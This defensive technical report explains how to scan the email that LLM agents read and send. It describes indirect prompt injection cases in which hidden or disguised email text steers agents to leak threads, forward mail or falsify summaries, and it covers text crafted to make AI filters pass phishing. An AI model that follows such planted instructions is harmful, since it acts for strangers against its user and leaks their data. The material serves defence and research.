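# Screening the email that AI agents read and send

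## How an email agent works and where its mail can be checked

An email agent is a language model connected to a mailbox, with tools to search, read, draft, send or delete mail. A user can ask it to summarise the morning's messages, find an invoice or answer a customer. Much of the mail it reads comes from strangers and may contain text meant to steer the agent. The mail it sends goes out under the user's name and may carry private material to someone who shouldn't have it. A scanner is software that checks a message before the agent reads it or before it is sent, and returns a verdict (a label, a score or both). The scanner's position in the agent's workflow strongly affects what it can find.

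### From request to answer

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on deployed email agents, divides such an agent into three parts. The language model interprets the request and chooses the next step, but has no direct access to the mailbox. The framework, which is ordinary software such as LangChain, assembles the model's input and runs the operations the model selects. The email service stores the messages and carries out the actual searches, sends and deletions.

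Suppose the user types "summarise today's mail".

1. The framework sends the model a first input: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, and a description of each available tool. It contains no email yet.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation. Here it asks for a search for messages with today's date.
3. The framework runs the search, and the email service returns the messages.
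4. The framework adds their text to the earlier input and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model writes the summary, or makes another tool call (to open an attachment, say), and the loop goes round once more.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same loop and leaves the application's own code to execute every call. When a model "sends an email", it produces a recipient and a body in a fixed format, and another program has to act on them. Most opportunities to check outgoing mail exist because producing the call and executing it are separate steps.

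The programmer assembles the input at step 4 as separate messages, but the model receives it as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the library converts the list of messages into this sequence and adds special control tokens to mark where each speaker's part begins. *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of the company's course on agents, calls the separate messages an abstraction of the user interface. OpenAI also puts tool descriptions into the sequence, as part of the system message. So by step 4 one sequence holds the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's three words and perhaps twenty emails from other people.

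Wu and colleagues give this a compact notation, slightly simplified here. The context on which the model decides at step t is

Cₜ = ⟨P, I, Mₜ, Ω⟩

where P is the system prompt, I the user's instruction, Mₜ the mail retrieved so far and Ω the set of tools. At the first step M is empty; after the search it contains the day's messages. The developer controls P and Ω, and the user controls I. Anybody who knows the user's address can write part of M. From all four together the model picks its next action, so the same three-word request can lead to different actions on different days, depending on what came in the post.

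### Why instructions and data run together

Older software can prevent this sort of mixing. A program that looks up a customer's name in a database can send the command and the name separately, as a "parameterised query", so the database engine never interprets the name as a command, even if a malicious customer types one into the form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", which the model predicts from all the text so far.

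Control tokens mark each speaker, and developers train models to give more weight to the system prompt and the user than to retrieved text. A parameterised query guarantees that its inputs are treated only as data, but this training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in retrieved text. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported tests of nine models of that period and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor fine-tuning the models separated the two reliably while keeping the model useful.

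More recent work suggests why the markers have so little effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical text wrapped in different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. When they then tested text written in the style of one role but marked as another, the activations mostly matched the style. Text that sounds like a user produces activations much like those of a user's text, even when it is marked as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

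Some researchers are trying to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes applying a fixed rotation to data tokens, so that the model represents a token differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. A company renting a model from a provider can't do this, because it requires changing the model's computation. It can put delimiters around the email text and add a warning to ignore any instructions inside. Both are worth having, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

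Indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short) exploits this weakness by planting text in material an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker instead of its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe it. The term "prompt injection" already existed, but people assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, the attacker needs no access to the application. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built around GPT-4. They also named email as a delivery route, and a particularly direct one, since the attacker can send the text to the victim instead of leaving it on a web page and waiting. An assistant that both reads and sends mail could send private data to the attacker, or send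 the planted text to the user's contacts. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that a single email can be enough for an attack.

Models refuse many injections. An unexplained demand to forward private mail conflicts with the system prompt and the user's request, and safety training makes refusal even more likely. David C thinks builders can reduce the remaining risk but shouldn't expect to eliminate it. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He advises suspicion of any product that claims to stop injection completely, which would include scanners.

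### The parts of an email, and what its sender can prove

An email has headers and a body, and it may include attachments, which are separate files inside the same message. The headers include the sender, recipients, subject, date and a record of the servers that handled the message. The body often comes in two versions, plain text and HTML (the formatting language of web pages), and a mail program normally displays only one. HTML can also contain text that never appears on the screen but that a program reading the source will pick up. An agent may therefore get text from a message that its user would not see.

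Anyone can type any address into the From header. Three mechanisms let a receiving server check the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

| Mechanism | Domain it checks | Meaning of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The return address given to the receiving server during delivery | That domain authorised the sending server |
| DKIM | The domain named in a cryptographic signature | That domain signed the message, and the signed parts arrived unchanged |
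| DMARC | The domain in the From header | SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the one in the From header |

DMARC exists because SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain other than the one in the sender address that the reader sees. It requires at least one of them to pass for a matching domain. For example, if a shop at example.com sends its newsletter through a mailing company and the return address uses the company's domain, SPF passes for that domain instead of the shop's. DMARC still passes if the message also carries a valid DKIM signature from example.com. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), allows two degrees of matching. Strict alignment requires identical domains, while relaxed alignment accepts domains under the same organisation, such as news.example.com and example.com.

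SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate domains, not the people who send messages or what the messages say. Under the IETF's standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, a signing domain claims "some responsibility" for a message, and the signer need not be the author. Hansen, in *DomainKeys Identified Mail*, adds that a valid signature shows the signed content to be unmodified, though the content may still be false. Herr and Levine list content analysis, lookalike domains and deceptive display names (the "Accounts Department" that appears beside an address) as outside DMARC's scope. An attacker who registers a domain and configures it properly will pass all three checks, as will one who has broken into a colleague's account. Failure isn't conclusive either, because some messages that make authorised use of a domain still fail DMARC. A scanner can therefore treat the results as evidence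 of where a message came from, but a message from a verified domain can still contain an injection.

### Four places for a check

Mail can first be checked before delivery, at the gateway that receives an organisation's mail. A scanner there has the complete message, including attachments, the address of the server that delivered it and the authentication results. It may also have the traffic to other mailboxes, which helps when the same text is sent to two hundred employees at once. It does not have the user's request to the agent, and it usually cannot tell whether an agent will read the message. A line asking the reader to send a signed contract to a certain address could be routine business or an attack, and the scanner must classify it without that request. The gateway also scans each message only once, so mail already in the mailbox when the user connects an agent has been checked only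 on arrival, perhaps by a filter that did not check for injections.

The next place is inside the framework, between steps 3 and 4 of the loop, before the retrieved text enters the model's context. Here the scanner can have both the user's request and the exact text the model is about to receive, and it can examine old mail as easily as new. It may lack the evidence from delivery, however. An example in the developer guide from Nylas, a company that sells programmers a connection to mailboxes, fetches only a message's standard fields, so a builder who wants the full headers has to make sure the framework collects them. An organisation that runs its own open-weight model can also check the model's internal activations for signs of an injection. Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that such a detector can block an input only if it works before the model starts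 to respond; one that relies on the response can only monitor, or act late.

Once the model has made a tool call, the framework can compare the operation, recipient and body with the user's request before running the call. For example, a request to summarise today's mail doesn't require sending any. Nylas recommends using ordinary code to compare every recipient, including those copied in, with a list of approved addresses. This check takes under a millisecond, and injected text can't override it. In the same guide, Nylas acknowledges that such code can't interpret meaning, so a hostile message to an approved recipient would go through. David C likewise puts more weight on fixed rules that limit a system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also suggests logging tool calls, because failed ones may reveal an attacker still refining the attack. Checking tool calls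 also covers deletions, which don't produce an outgoing message. It can't prevent harm in the answer itself, such as when an injection makes the agent misreport an email in its summary, because that requires no further tool call.

The last place is the outgoing side of the mail system, after the framework has run the call and before the message leaves. Data loss prevention (DLP), which checks outgoing content for information that should not leave, is traditionally done here. The scanner has the finished message, including any attachment or earlier thread that the tool call may have identified only by a reference number. It also checks drafts that the agent wrote and the user sent later without reading closely. But it again lacks the user's request, and it also lacks the email that prompted the reply. Unless the framework passes along some record of the request, the scanner cannot determine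 whether the user or a stranger asked for a contract to be sent to an outside lawyer.

### Measuring a scanner

Take an invented day's mail of 10,000 messages, 50 of which contain an injection.

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the scanner flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real attacks, 45 out of 244, or about 18%. About four out of five alarms on this day are false, despite the high recall and low false positive rate, because harmless mail is so much more common than attacks.

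Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues ran 480 controlled trials of an attack designed for email agents and succeeded in 353 (73.5%), while older attacks built from general templates succeeded between 4.6% and 8.1% of the time. The 73.5% figure applies only to this attack on the agents tested, and it counts single attempts, though an attacker can send more than one email.

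A scanner's recall does not by itself determine the attack success rate, because some injections fail even when the scanner misses them. Suppose that without a scanner the agent would have followed 20 of the 50 attacks in the table, a success rate of 40%. The scanner stops 45. If all five that it misses are among the 20, the success rate falls to 10%, so a scanner with 90% recall has cut it by only three quarters. Gupta and Tembey found that PIShield, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, was also worse at detecting the attacks that worked. They tested it on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and measured how often an attack scored higher than a harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure was 0.898 for attacks that the model ignored and 0.637 for attacks that worked.

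## Deciding what the scanner should catch

Calculating recall or precision requires a set of messages already sorted into attacks and harmless mail. All 50 attacks in the invented day's mail contained an injection, but a scanner for an email agent should look for other risks too. A phishing message can steal a password whether or not a language model reads it, and an agent can send a customer's file to the wrong person with no attacker involved. A list of these risks should also name who or what each one deceives, because a message that fools a filter needs a different check from one that fools a person.

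### Risks in incoming mail

| Risk | Harm | Who is deceived | A harmless-looking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt commands to the agent | The agent leaks, deletes or sends mail for a stranger | The agent | A delivery notice whose last line addresses AI assistants and asks them to copy the thread elsewhere |
| Requests phrased as ordinary work mail | The same, through an action that looks routine | The agent, and sometimes the user | A supplier's note asking for the signed contract at a new address |
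| False claims about the mailbox or system | The agent responds to a situation that doesn't exist | The agent | A notice that yesterday's message failed and needs sending again |
| Text meant to distort a summary | The user decides on false facts | The user, through the agent | An invoice that shows one amount on the screen and produces a summary with another |
| Text meant to make an AI filter pass the message | A malicious message reaches the inbox | The filter | A reminder about loyalty points with pages of a story hidden beneath it |
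| Conventional phishing, payment fraud and malware | Stolen passwords, lost money, an infected computer | The user, and any agent that can open links or files | A colleague's shared document with a link that expires today |

By prompt injection, most people mean overt commands. ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw that came to light in September 2025 and that OpenAI has since fixed, relied on one. Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, describes how an email with a hidden prompt led an agent connected to the victim's mailbox to disclose sensitive information without any action by the user. Such commands have a recognisable form, because few genuine correspondents write to the recipient's software. A malicious request phrased as ordinary work is harder to recognise, because it may use the same words a real supplier used last year. The only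 signs may be the new address, the document requested, or the fact that the user asked only for a summary.

An attacker can deceive an agent with false claims about the system because the agent learns the state of the mailbox from text, some of which the attacker can write. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the examples the security company Barracuda published in October 2026 include a fake maintenance-mode request meant to make a support bot reveal its configuration. Ordinary code can often check such claims. For example, the mail service records whether yesterday's message was sent, so the agent doesn't need to rely on an email about it.

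Summaries can be wrong without any sign to the reader. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook summariser on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and gave it two versions of an email that looked virtually identical on the screen. One contained 472 characters of hidden text, nearly half of what the model received. All ten summaries of that version gave a false date and a false invoice amount, more than five times the real one. They also left out the real deadline, and none mentioned that the email contradicted itself. The ten summaries of the clean version contained none of these errors.

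Gibney fixed the criteria for success beforehand, but tested only one message on one model, with no guardrails and a two-sentence system prompt. The test also ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the ten runs are closer to one result repeated than to ten independent ones. They show that the attack can work on an unprotected summariser, but don't establish its success rate against commercial products. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at Permiso, another security company, used text in emails to manipulate the summaries of one commercial product, Microsoft Copilot, potentially inserting deceptive security alerts. Since such an attack needs no tool call, a scanner has to catch the text on its way in, or compare the finished summary with the message the user would see.

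Attackers also write text to fool the filter. Some include instructions for it. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling a language model to classify the message as benign. Others pad a phishing message with harmless text, so that the scam makes up only a small part of what the filter reads. Padding isn't an injection in the sense defined earlier, because it contains no instruction and its target isn't an agent working for a user. Sublime Security, an email security company, uses the term differently. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls hidden text that confuses a filter "indirect" injection and attacks on agents "direct" injection. Anyone comparing vendors' figures has to check which of the two each vendor counted. The scanner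 should catch text aimed at filters whatever it is called, because a scanner built on a language model can itself be a target.

Conventional threats make up a large share of all mail. Barracuda analysed more than 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and classed one in three as malicious or unwanted spam, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally, Warns Barracuda Networks*. Phishing accounted for 48% of the malicious activity. A builder may reasonably leave these threats to the organisation's existing filter, but the emails it misses become more dangerous once an agent is connected. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes a user who ignores a suspicious email and then asks an assistant to summarise the inbox. The assistant, which the user trusts, may repeat the message as an urgent recommendation.

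### Risks in outgoing mail

| Risk | Harm | Who is deceived | A harmless-looking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, personal data and confidential content | Someone without a right to the information receives it | The agent, if an injection asked for it; otherwise perhaps nobody | A helpful answer to a customer, with another customer's details in the quoted thread |
| Mail to the wrong recipient | Suitable content reaches an unsuitable reader | Often nobody; the agent or user, if the address imitates a real one | A contract sent to the wrong one of two people called Maria |
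| Phishing or spam sent by a hijacked agent | Recipients lose money or passwords, and other servers start to distrust the owner's domain | Recipients and their filters | A two-line note in the owner's usual style, with a link to an invoice |
| Injected text forwarded to other agents | The attack reaches mailboxes that the attacker never wrote to | The next agent | A forwarded thread with an accurate covering note and the planted text still at the bottom |

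An agent can leak private data without being attacked. When it draws on earlier emails to answer a customer, it can include a password or somebody else's medical details because they were in the thread. A scanner that looks only for signs of injection will let that message through. Exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it, may produce an outgoing email that looks exactly the same. The checks for both have to examine the content itself.

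An email stating an employee's salary is proper when it goes to that employee but a breach when it goes to a colleague with a similar name. The builder therefore has to define this risk by both content and recipient, for example "payroll data to anyone other than its subject or the payroll department". A rule that bans salaries from all outgoing mail would stop the payroll department from working, and a list of approved addresses would still let the email go to the wrong approved person.

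Phishing from a hijacked agent can be hard to distinguish from its owner's mail. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes attackers who had already taken over an employee's account. They used Copilot to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style, drawing on an open thread between the two. The executive took the link in it for an invoice and clicked. The attack didn't involve injection, but an injected agent that can read old threads and send mail could produce the same kind of message. A check for unusual style would probably have found nothing wrong. The link, and the fact that the owner never asked for the message to be sent, would have been better evidence.

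Greshake and colleagues foresaw that agents could forward planted text to other agents. This can happen even when an agent is only doing what its user asked. For example, a user may ask an agent to send a colleague a thread that contains an attacker's text. The colleague's agent then receives that text from a familiar internal address, with valid authentication. Outgoing checks should therefore search quoted and forwarded material for injections, even when the new text above it is harmless.

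### What attackers have been sending

Barracuda's October account describes the clearest published case of a single message aimed at both the user and the assistant. Infosecurity Magazine describes a sample that resembled ordinary internal correspondence. It had the same address in the From and To fields, came from a public-sector domain, and carried a trusted spam confidence score. The message included a password-protected attachment for the user to open, with the password in the body. Barracuda says this creates a blind spot for traditional controls, presumably because a scanner can't open the file without the password. The message also contained hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent, which gave the attacker a second chance if the user had ignored it.

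In another of Barracuda's examples, a hidden block in an invoice email instructed the summarising AI to add a false priority action to change a vendor's payment details. Arntz observes that the attacker wants the AI to present the fraudulent request as its own recommendation, not just repeat it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz also notes that hidden text reaches the model only if the tool extracts it from the email, so finding an injection in a message doesn't establish that any assistant read it, let alone followed it.

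In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, who work on machine learning and detection at Sublime, described two phishing messages that attackers had padded with harmless text. A fake cloud-storage renewal contained copy from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance notice contained part of a romance novel. The attackers apparently chose the newsletter because spam filters had already let it through. Bertiger and Wescott think such padding could lead an AI to judge a message benign if the harmless text is rich enough and the other signs of fraud are weak. Sublime's own system caught both messages, and in the cloud-storage case it had other evidence: an impersonated brand, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender.

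Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview, and said of the tactic, "We did not see it work". His account is useful evidence about Sublime's product but weaker evidence about other filters, and a company has trouble counting the messages its own system wrongly passes. In July, Barracuda reported the same tactic on a much larger scale, under the name "text salting". Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks and calls the tactic effective against both traditional and AI-powered products. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* adds that the senders used infrastructure configured with DKIM, so the messages could also pass authentication checks.

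By June Sublime had found an attack closer to the familiar picture of prompt injection. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a password-stealing campaign whose email also contained invented browser data, written partly as though an AI were describing its own behaviour. The data made a false claim about the state of a system, but its target was a security scanner. Scholten and Filar say that almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in real mail is an attempt to get a benign verdict. In May, Bertiger and Wescott had called injection against agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept" and expected little of it until such agents became normal. That judgement may already be going out of date, since on 26 October Sublime announced a report on an invoice-fraud campaign with injection aimed at email agents.

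None of these reports gives a measured rate of injections in ordinary mail for late 2026 or any earlier period, and the figures that look like such a rate count something else.

- Bertiger and Wescott put injection "in headline form", meaning the blatant commands familiar from the press, at less than 1%, but don't say of what. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* turned this into a share of all traffic seen, and applied it to the padded messages instead of the blatant commands.
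- Addison reports a 90% rise, since late 2025, in the number of Darktrace customer deployments showing signals of possible injection. Without a starting number, that could mean a rise from 10 deployments to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Addison also says that only a handful of victims are confirmed.
- Microsoft (2026) searched mail for a kind of invisible character that attackers can use to hide injections. Hits rose from about 21,000 on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. In a sample of the flagged messages, Microsoft found no hidden instructions at all. The senders were using the characters to break up words such as "funding", so that filters would not recognise them.

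Estimating the threat by counting suspicious features can be very inaccurate. In the Microsoft case, the count would have been wrong by a million messages a day. The case also supports a broad list of risks, because a search for injections found a large phishing campaign. Until better figures exist, a builder can't assume that the invented rate of 50 attacks in 10,000 messages is close to the true one. If the true rate were 5 in 10,000, the scanner described earlier, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 2% instead of 18%.

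### When a request counts as an injection

Whether a text is an injection depends on its writer's purpose, which a scanner can't observe. It can check only the words and sometimes the sender, the recipients and the user's request. For example, if a message with an invoice attached reads "please forward this to finance", a scanner can't tell from the words alone whether it is an injection.

| Sender | The user's request to the agent | What forwarding it would amount to |
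|---|---|---|
| The user's manager | Deal with whatever my manager sends | Doing the task |
| The user's manager | Summarise today's mail | Exceeding the task; the summary should mention the request |
| A stranger with a false invoice | Summarise today's mail | Carrying out an attack that the user never authorised |
| A stranger with a false invoice | Forward supplier invoices to finance | Doing the task, and helping a fraudster |

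The manager's message is harmless in both cases where it appears, although in one of them the agent should not forward the invoice. If the agent forwards it anyway, it has made a mistake, but nobody has attacked it. The stranger's invoice is hostile in both of its cases. But when the user has asked for invoices to go to finance, comparing it with the user's request reveals nothing wrong, so someone has to check the supplier and the bank details instead.

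The addressee matters too. A manager may write "please forward this to finance" to a colleague and copy the user in, or the sentence may sit at the bottom of a thread where somebody dealt with it months ago. Neither is a request to the user or their agent. Knowing the sender doesn't prove that a request is genuine, because attackers take over real accounts. Barracuda found that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover a month, according to SME Channels. A message from the manager's stolen account can have the same words, sender, addressee and authentication results as a genuine one.

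A security newsletter poses the opposite problem, because it may quote an attack in full to warn its readers. Before the February surge, many of the remaining hits on Microsoft's search came from harmless sources, including researchers forwarding or testing messages that contained the suspicious characters. A scanner's test set needs plenty of these hard negatives, which are harmless messages that resemble attacks. Exempting anything presented as a quotation would be a poor solution, since attackers can present their text that way too. An agent might also conceivably follow an attack that a newsletter quoted only as a warning.

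Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, names calendar invitations alongside emails and PDFs as material that could lead an assistant to expose company data. A scanner can better judge an invitation by whether it asks for something beyond attendance, such as private data or action on other messages, than by whether it contains instructions. Ordinary invitations often tell people to join at a link, enter a code or bring the latest sales figures. A person would take the figures to the meeting, but an agent asked to "prepare for tomorrow's meetings" might send them to the organiser, who could be anyone with the user's address.

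An automatic reply may come from someone the user wrote to first, often in the same thread, and it commonly says that the person is away and that a colleague at another address can help. If an agent is trying to get a contract signed, following that advice means sending the contract to somebody the user never mentioned. The suggestion is usually helpful, but an attacker who controlled the absent person's account would write the same thing. Notices of failed delivery raise a similar problem, because they are true statements about the mail system that arrive as email. A scanner that treated every such statement as an attack would hide real errors, so the agent's software should check the event in the mail service's own records.

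These cases suggest a rule for labelling test messages that doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intent. A message is an injection if its text would lead the agent to do or report something that the user hasn't asked for and that the sender has no authority to request. A separate label can cover honest requests that the agent should pass on to the user without acting on them, such as the manager's sentence when the user wanted only a summary. If a builder labels those requests as attacks, the scanner will learn to block ordinary work. If the builder groups them with harmless mail and doesn't record the difference, tests won't reveal an agent that obeys every polite request it reads.

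### Comparing the list with a product's categories

Mails.ai, an email service for agents, scans each incoming message for six categories of prompt injection and attaches a score between 0 and 1. Its help page, *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*, lists the categories as instruction override, role hijacking, token injection, data exfiltration, jailbreaks and tool invocation. The page doesn't define them, so any comparison has to be based on the names.

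Four of the names seem to describe ways of gaining control over a model. Instruction override would replace the agent's instructions, and role hijacking would replace its identity. Token injection presumably means imitating the model's control tokens, and a jailbreak gets a model to act against its safety training. Data exfiltration and tool invocation describe what the attacker wants the agent to do once it complies. A message can therefore belong to several categories, and the page's illustration shows one flagged for both instruction override and data exfiltration.

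Together the six cover overt commands well. They may also cover requests phrased as ordinary work, if the scanner counts a polite request for a document as data exfiltration, but then the hard cases are unavoidable. The page says short, direct requests can score 0.5 or more, the level at which it recommends holding a message for a person to decide. A manager's one-line instruction is one such request. The page also warns against treating a low score as proof that a message is safe.

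The scanner has no category for false claims about the mailbox, distorted summaries or text aimed at a filter. It may catch some of these under another category, since an attempt to distort a summary may also contain an instruction override, but a buyer would have to test for that. It also has no category for conventional phishing, payment fraud or malware, which is reasonable in a product for detecting injections as long as something else checks for them. It covers none of the four outgoing risks because it examines only inbound mail. Its data exfiltration label applies to a stranger's attempt to obtain information, not to a reply in which the agent has included a password.

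## Preparing a message for scanning

One email may contain several texts, such as a plain version, an HTML version with hidden passages, an old thread and a few attachments. The text prepared for the scanner must be the same text the agent will receive. Otherwise, an attacker can place an injection in the part that only the agent gets, and improving the detector won't help.

### Why programs disagree about the same email

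MIME, the standard that lets email carry more than plain text, divides a message into parts and gives each part a type and an encoding. Every program that handles the message works out for itself where the parts begin and how to decode them. Andarzian, Meyers and Poll, in *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*, gave the same automatically generated messages to a mail server, a spam filter, a virus scanner and a mail client, and compared the first three programs' readings with the client's. One message generator produced 448 disagreements and another produced 349. Many of these may be harmless, but some let mail past the filters. *Inbox Invasion* (2025) tested 16 detectors at popular services such as Gmail and iCloud, along with seven mail clients, and found 19 new evasion methods. Every service and client was vulnerable to at least one.

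Both studies concern mail that a person opens. An email agent adds another parser to the chain. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026), a proposal to the IETF and not a standard, requires "coverage equivalence", meaning that the detector's view of a message must be at least as broad as that of the program that opens it. A gateway can't determine in advance which program that will be, so Chen proposes that it scan every attachment that any supported client might plausibly show.

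When the scanner runs inside the agent's framework, it is simpler to parse the message once and give the same output to both the scanner and the agent, so that any parsing mistake affects both alike. This stops working if the agent can also get the message another way, such as through a tool that fetches the original source or opens an attachment later. That tool's output needs the same preparation and its own scan.

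### Parsing the parts

Parsing separates a message's headers, text versions and attachments, and undoes encodings such as Base64, which represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It should catch content that a simpler program would skip. In April 2026, for example, the email security company IRONSCALES flagged a phishing message with a second, complete email attached. Many gateways don't fully open such nested messages, according to the company's *The Attachment Inside the Attachment*. Forwarded mail and delivery notices legitimately use the same structure, so the parser should open nested messages rather than reject them.

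Chen recommends parsing each message twice, once strictly by the standards and once with the tolerance of common mail clients, and scanning everything that appears in either result. If the tolerant parse contains anything the strict one doesn't, Chen would by default quarantine the message or otherwise restrict its handling. Chen would reject or quarantine outright any message with a fault that leaves no single safe interpretation, such as two headers that give conflicting types for the same content. Chen would do the same with any message that exceeds set limits on size, nesting, unpacked archives or processing time.

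Strict checks can block genuine mail, because legitimate but faulty software also produces malformed messages. Kucherawy, in a collection of advice drafted for the IETF, argues from decades of experience that some tolerance is often better than rejection. Chen's rollout plan partly addresses this objection by only logging faults at first, so an operator can see how much genuine mail a rule would stop before turning it on. But small parsing errors can matter. Rapid7's *CVE-2024-39929* (2024) describes a flaw in the mail server Exim, which misread attachment names that ran over several lines and so could deliver executable files that an administrator had meant to block.

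### Finding what a person would see

The sender of an email can make its plain-text and HTML versions different. Comparing them catches an instruction in the version that the user's mail program doesn't display. The comparison will also flag many newsletters, because their plain-text version often contains only a link to open the message in a browser. A mismatch alone shouldn't count as an attack, but an amount, address or request that appears in only one version is stronger evidence. The scanner should check both versions, and the agent should get the one its user would see. If the software can't decode one version, the agent can work from the other, with a note that it couldn't be compared.

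To find hidden text, a scanner also has to compare the words in the HTML source with the words on the screen. The Hacker News' *New CSS Attacks Can Break Webmail* (2026) reports a demonstration in which a person saw harmless text while an AI browser read and followed hidden instructions in the same email.

Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, did this with ordinary tools. They stripped the HTML tags and styling from each message to get a first list of words. They then displayed the message in a browser, took a screenshot and ran optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image, to get a second. They measured the difference with the Jaccard distance,

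d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set of words in the source and B the set on the screen. If the source has 120 different words and 90 of them appear on the screen, d = 1 − 90/120 = 0.25. Identical sets give 0, and sets with nothing in common give 1.

Betts and colleagues inspected 984 spam emails by hand and found hidden content in 370 (38%). That share isn't an estimate of how common hiding is, because they chose the sample to cover many years, lengths and distances. Senders had added whole hidden passages to 214 emails and had broken up suspicious words with invisible characters in 186 (some did both). Broken words may barely change the distance, so the scanner also needs to check the styling directly for signs of hiding, such as tiny type or text in the background colour.

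A large distance can also mean that the rendering failed. Betts and colleagues discarded 499 of the 1,483 emails they first drew because of language-detection or processing errors, and most of these had large distances. They also excluded 1.26 million of 3.3 million HTML emails that relied on images stored elsewhere. A scanner has to handle such emails too, but fetching the images may tell the sender that somebody has opened the message, and the sender can change them afterwards. The scanner should therefore render without a network connection and record which images it couldn't load. If rendering fails, the scanner can treat all the source text as possibly hidden, and the agent can read the plain version once that version has passed the scan.

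Commercial filters have also had trouble with hidden text. In *Email Cloaking*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 16 kinds of invisible styling to known spam and sent 2,240 test messages to accounts at 14 providers. Some reached the inbox at 12 of the providers. The paper's detector then flagged 102,156 of 3.6 million real HTML spam emails, or about 2.8%. A manual check of 2,000 flagged messages found 27 errors, which *Email Cloaking* reports as a false positive rate of 1.35%. In this report's terms, that is a precision of 98.65%. Because every message was spam, the result doesn't show how many legitimate newsletters the detector would flag.

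Honest senders hide text for several reasons. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* mentions emails that carry separate layouts for phones and computers and display only one. Other emails include hidden descriptions for people who use screen readers, and deleting those would make the agent less useful to the users who most depend on it. The software can label such descriptions and pass them on after scanning. *Kobold letters* describes hidden text that becomes visible only when somebody forwards the message, so the software needs to check forwarded copies again.

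### Deleting hidden text or keeping it as evidence

Talos, Cisco's security research group, recommends removing hidden text before a message reaches other detection software. Its researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full source of a phishing email that posed as a password notice, and the model classed the intent as neutral. When they added a short piece of hidden text, it classed the intent as positive. Hidden text in other languages can also cause software to misidentify a message's language, and SC Media reports that the fake Booking.com invoice of September 2025 included comments in several languages. Running language detection on only the visible text avoids this problem.

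Deleting hidden text before the detector runs destroys evidence. An invoice with a hidden paragraph addressed to an AI is far more suspicious than the same invoice without one. Cisco Talos found hidden text much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, although it searched messages that customers had reclassified, which aren't representative of ordinary traffic.

It is better to delete hidden text from the agent's copy and give it to the detector as a separate input. If the detector scores the visible and hidden text separately, harmless text in one can't dilute an attack in the other. The scanner then receives more text than the agent, which coverage equivalence permits. The detector should treat hidden text by itself as weak evidence of an attack, and as strong evidence if it gives instructions or contradicts the visible message. Scoring the two separately requires a second pass through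 the detector, and the renderer may sometimes remove words that a person could read. The framework should therefore tell the agent that it removed text, without repeating the text.

### Characters and encoded text

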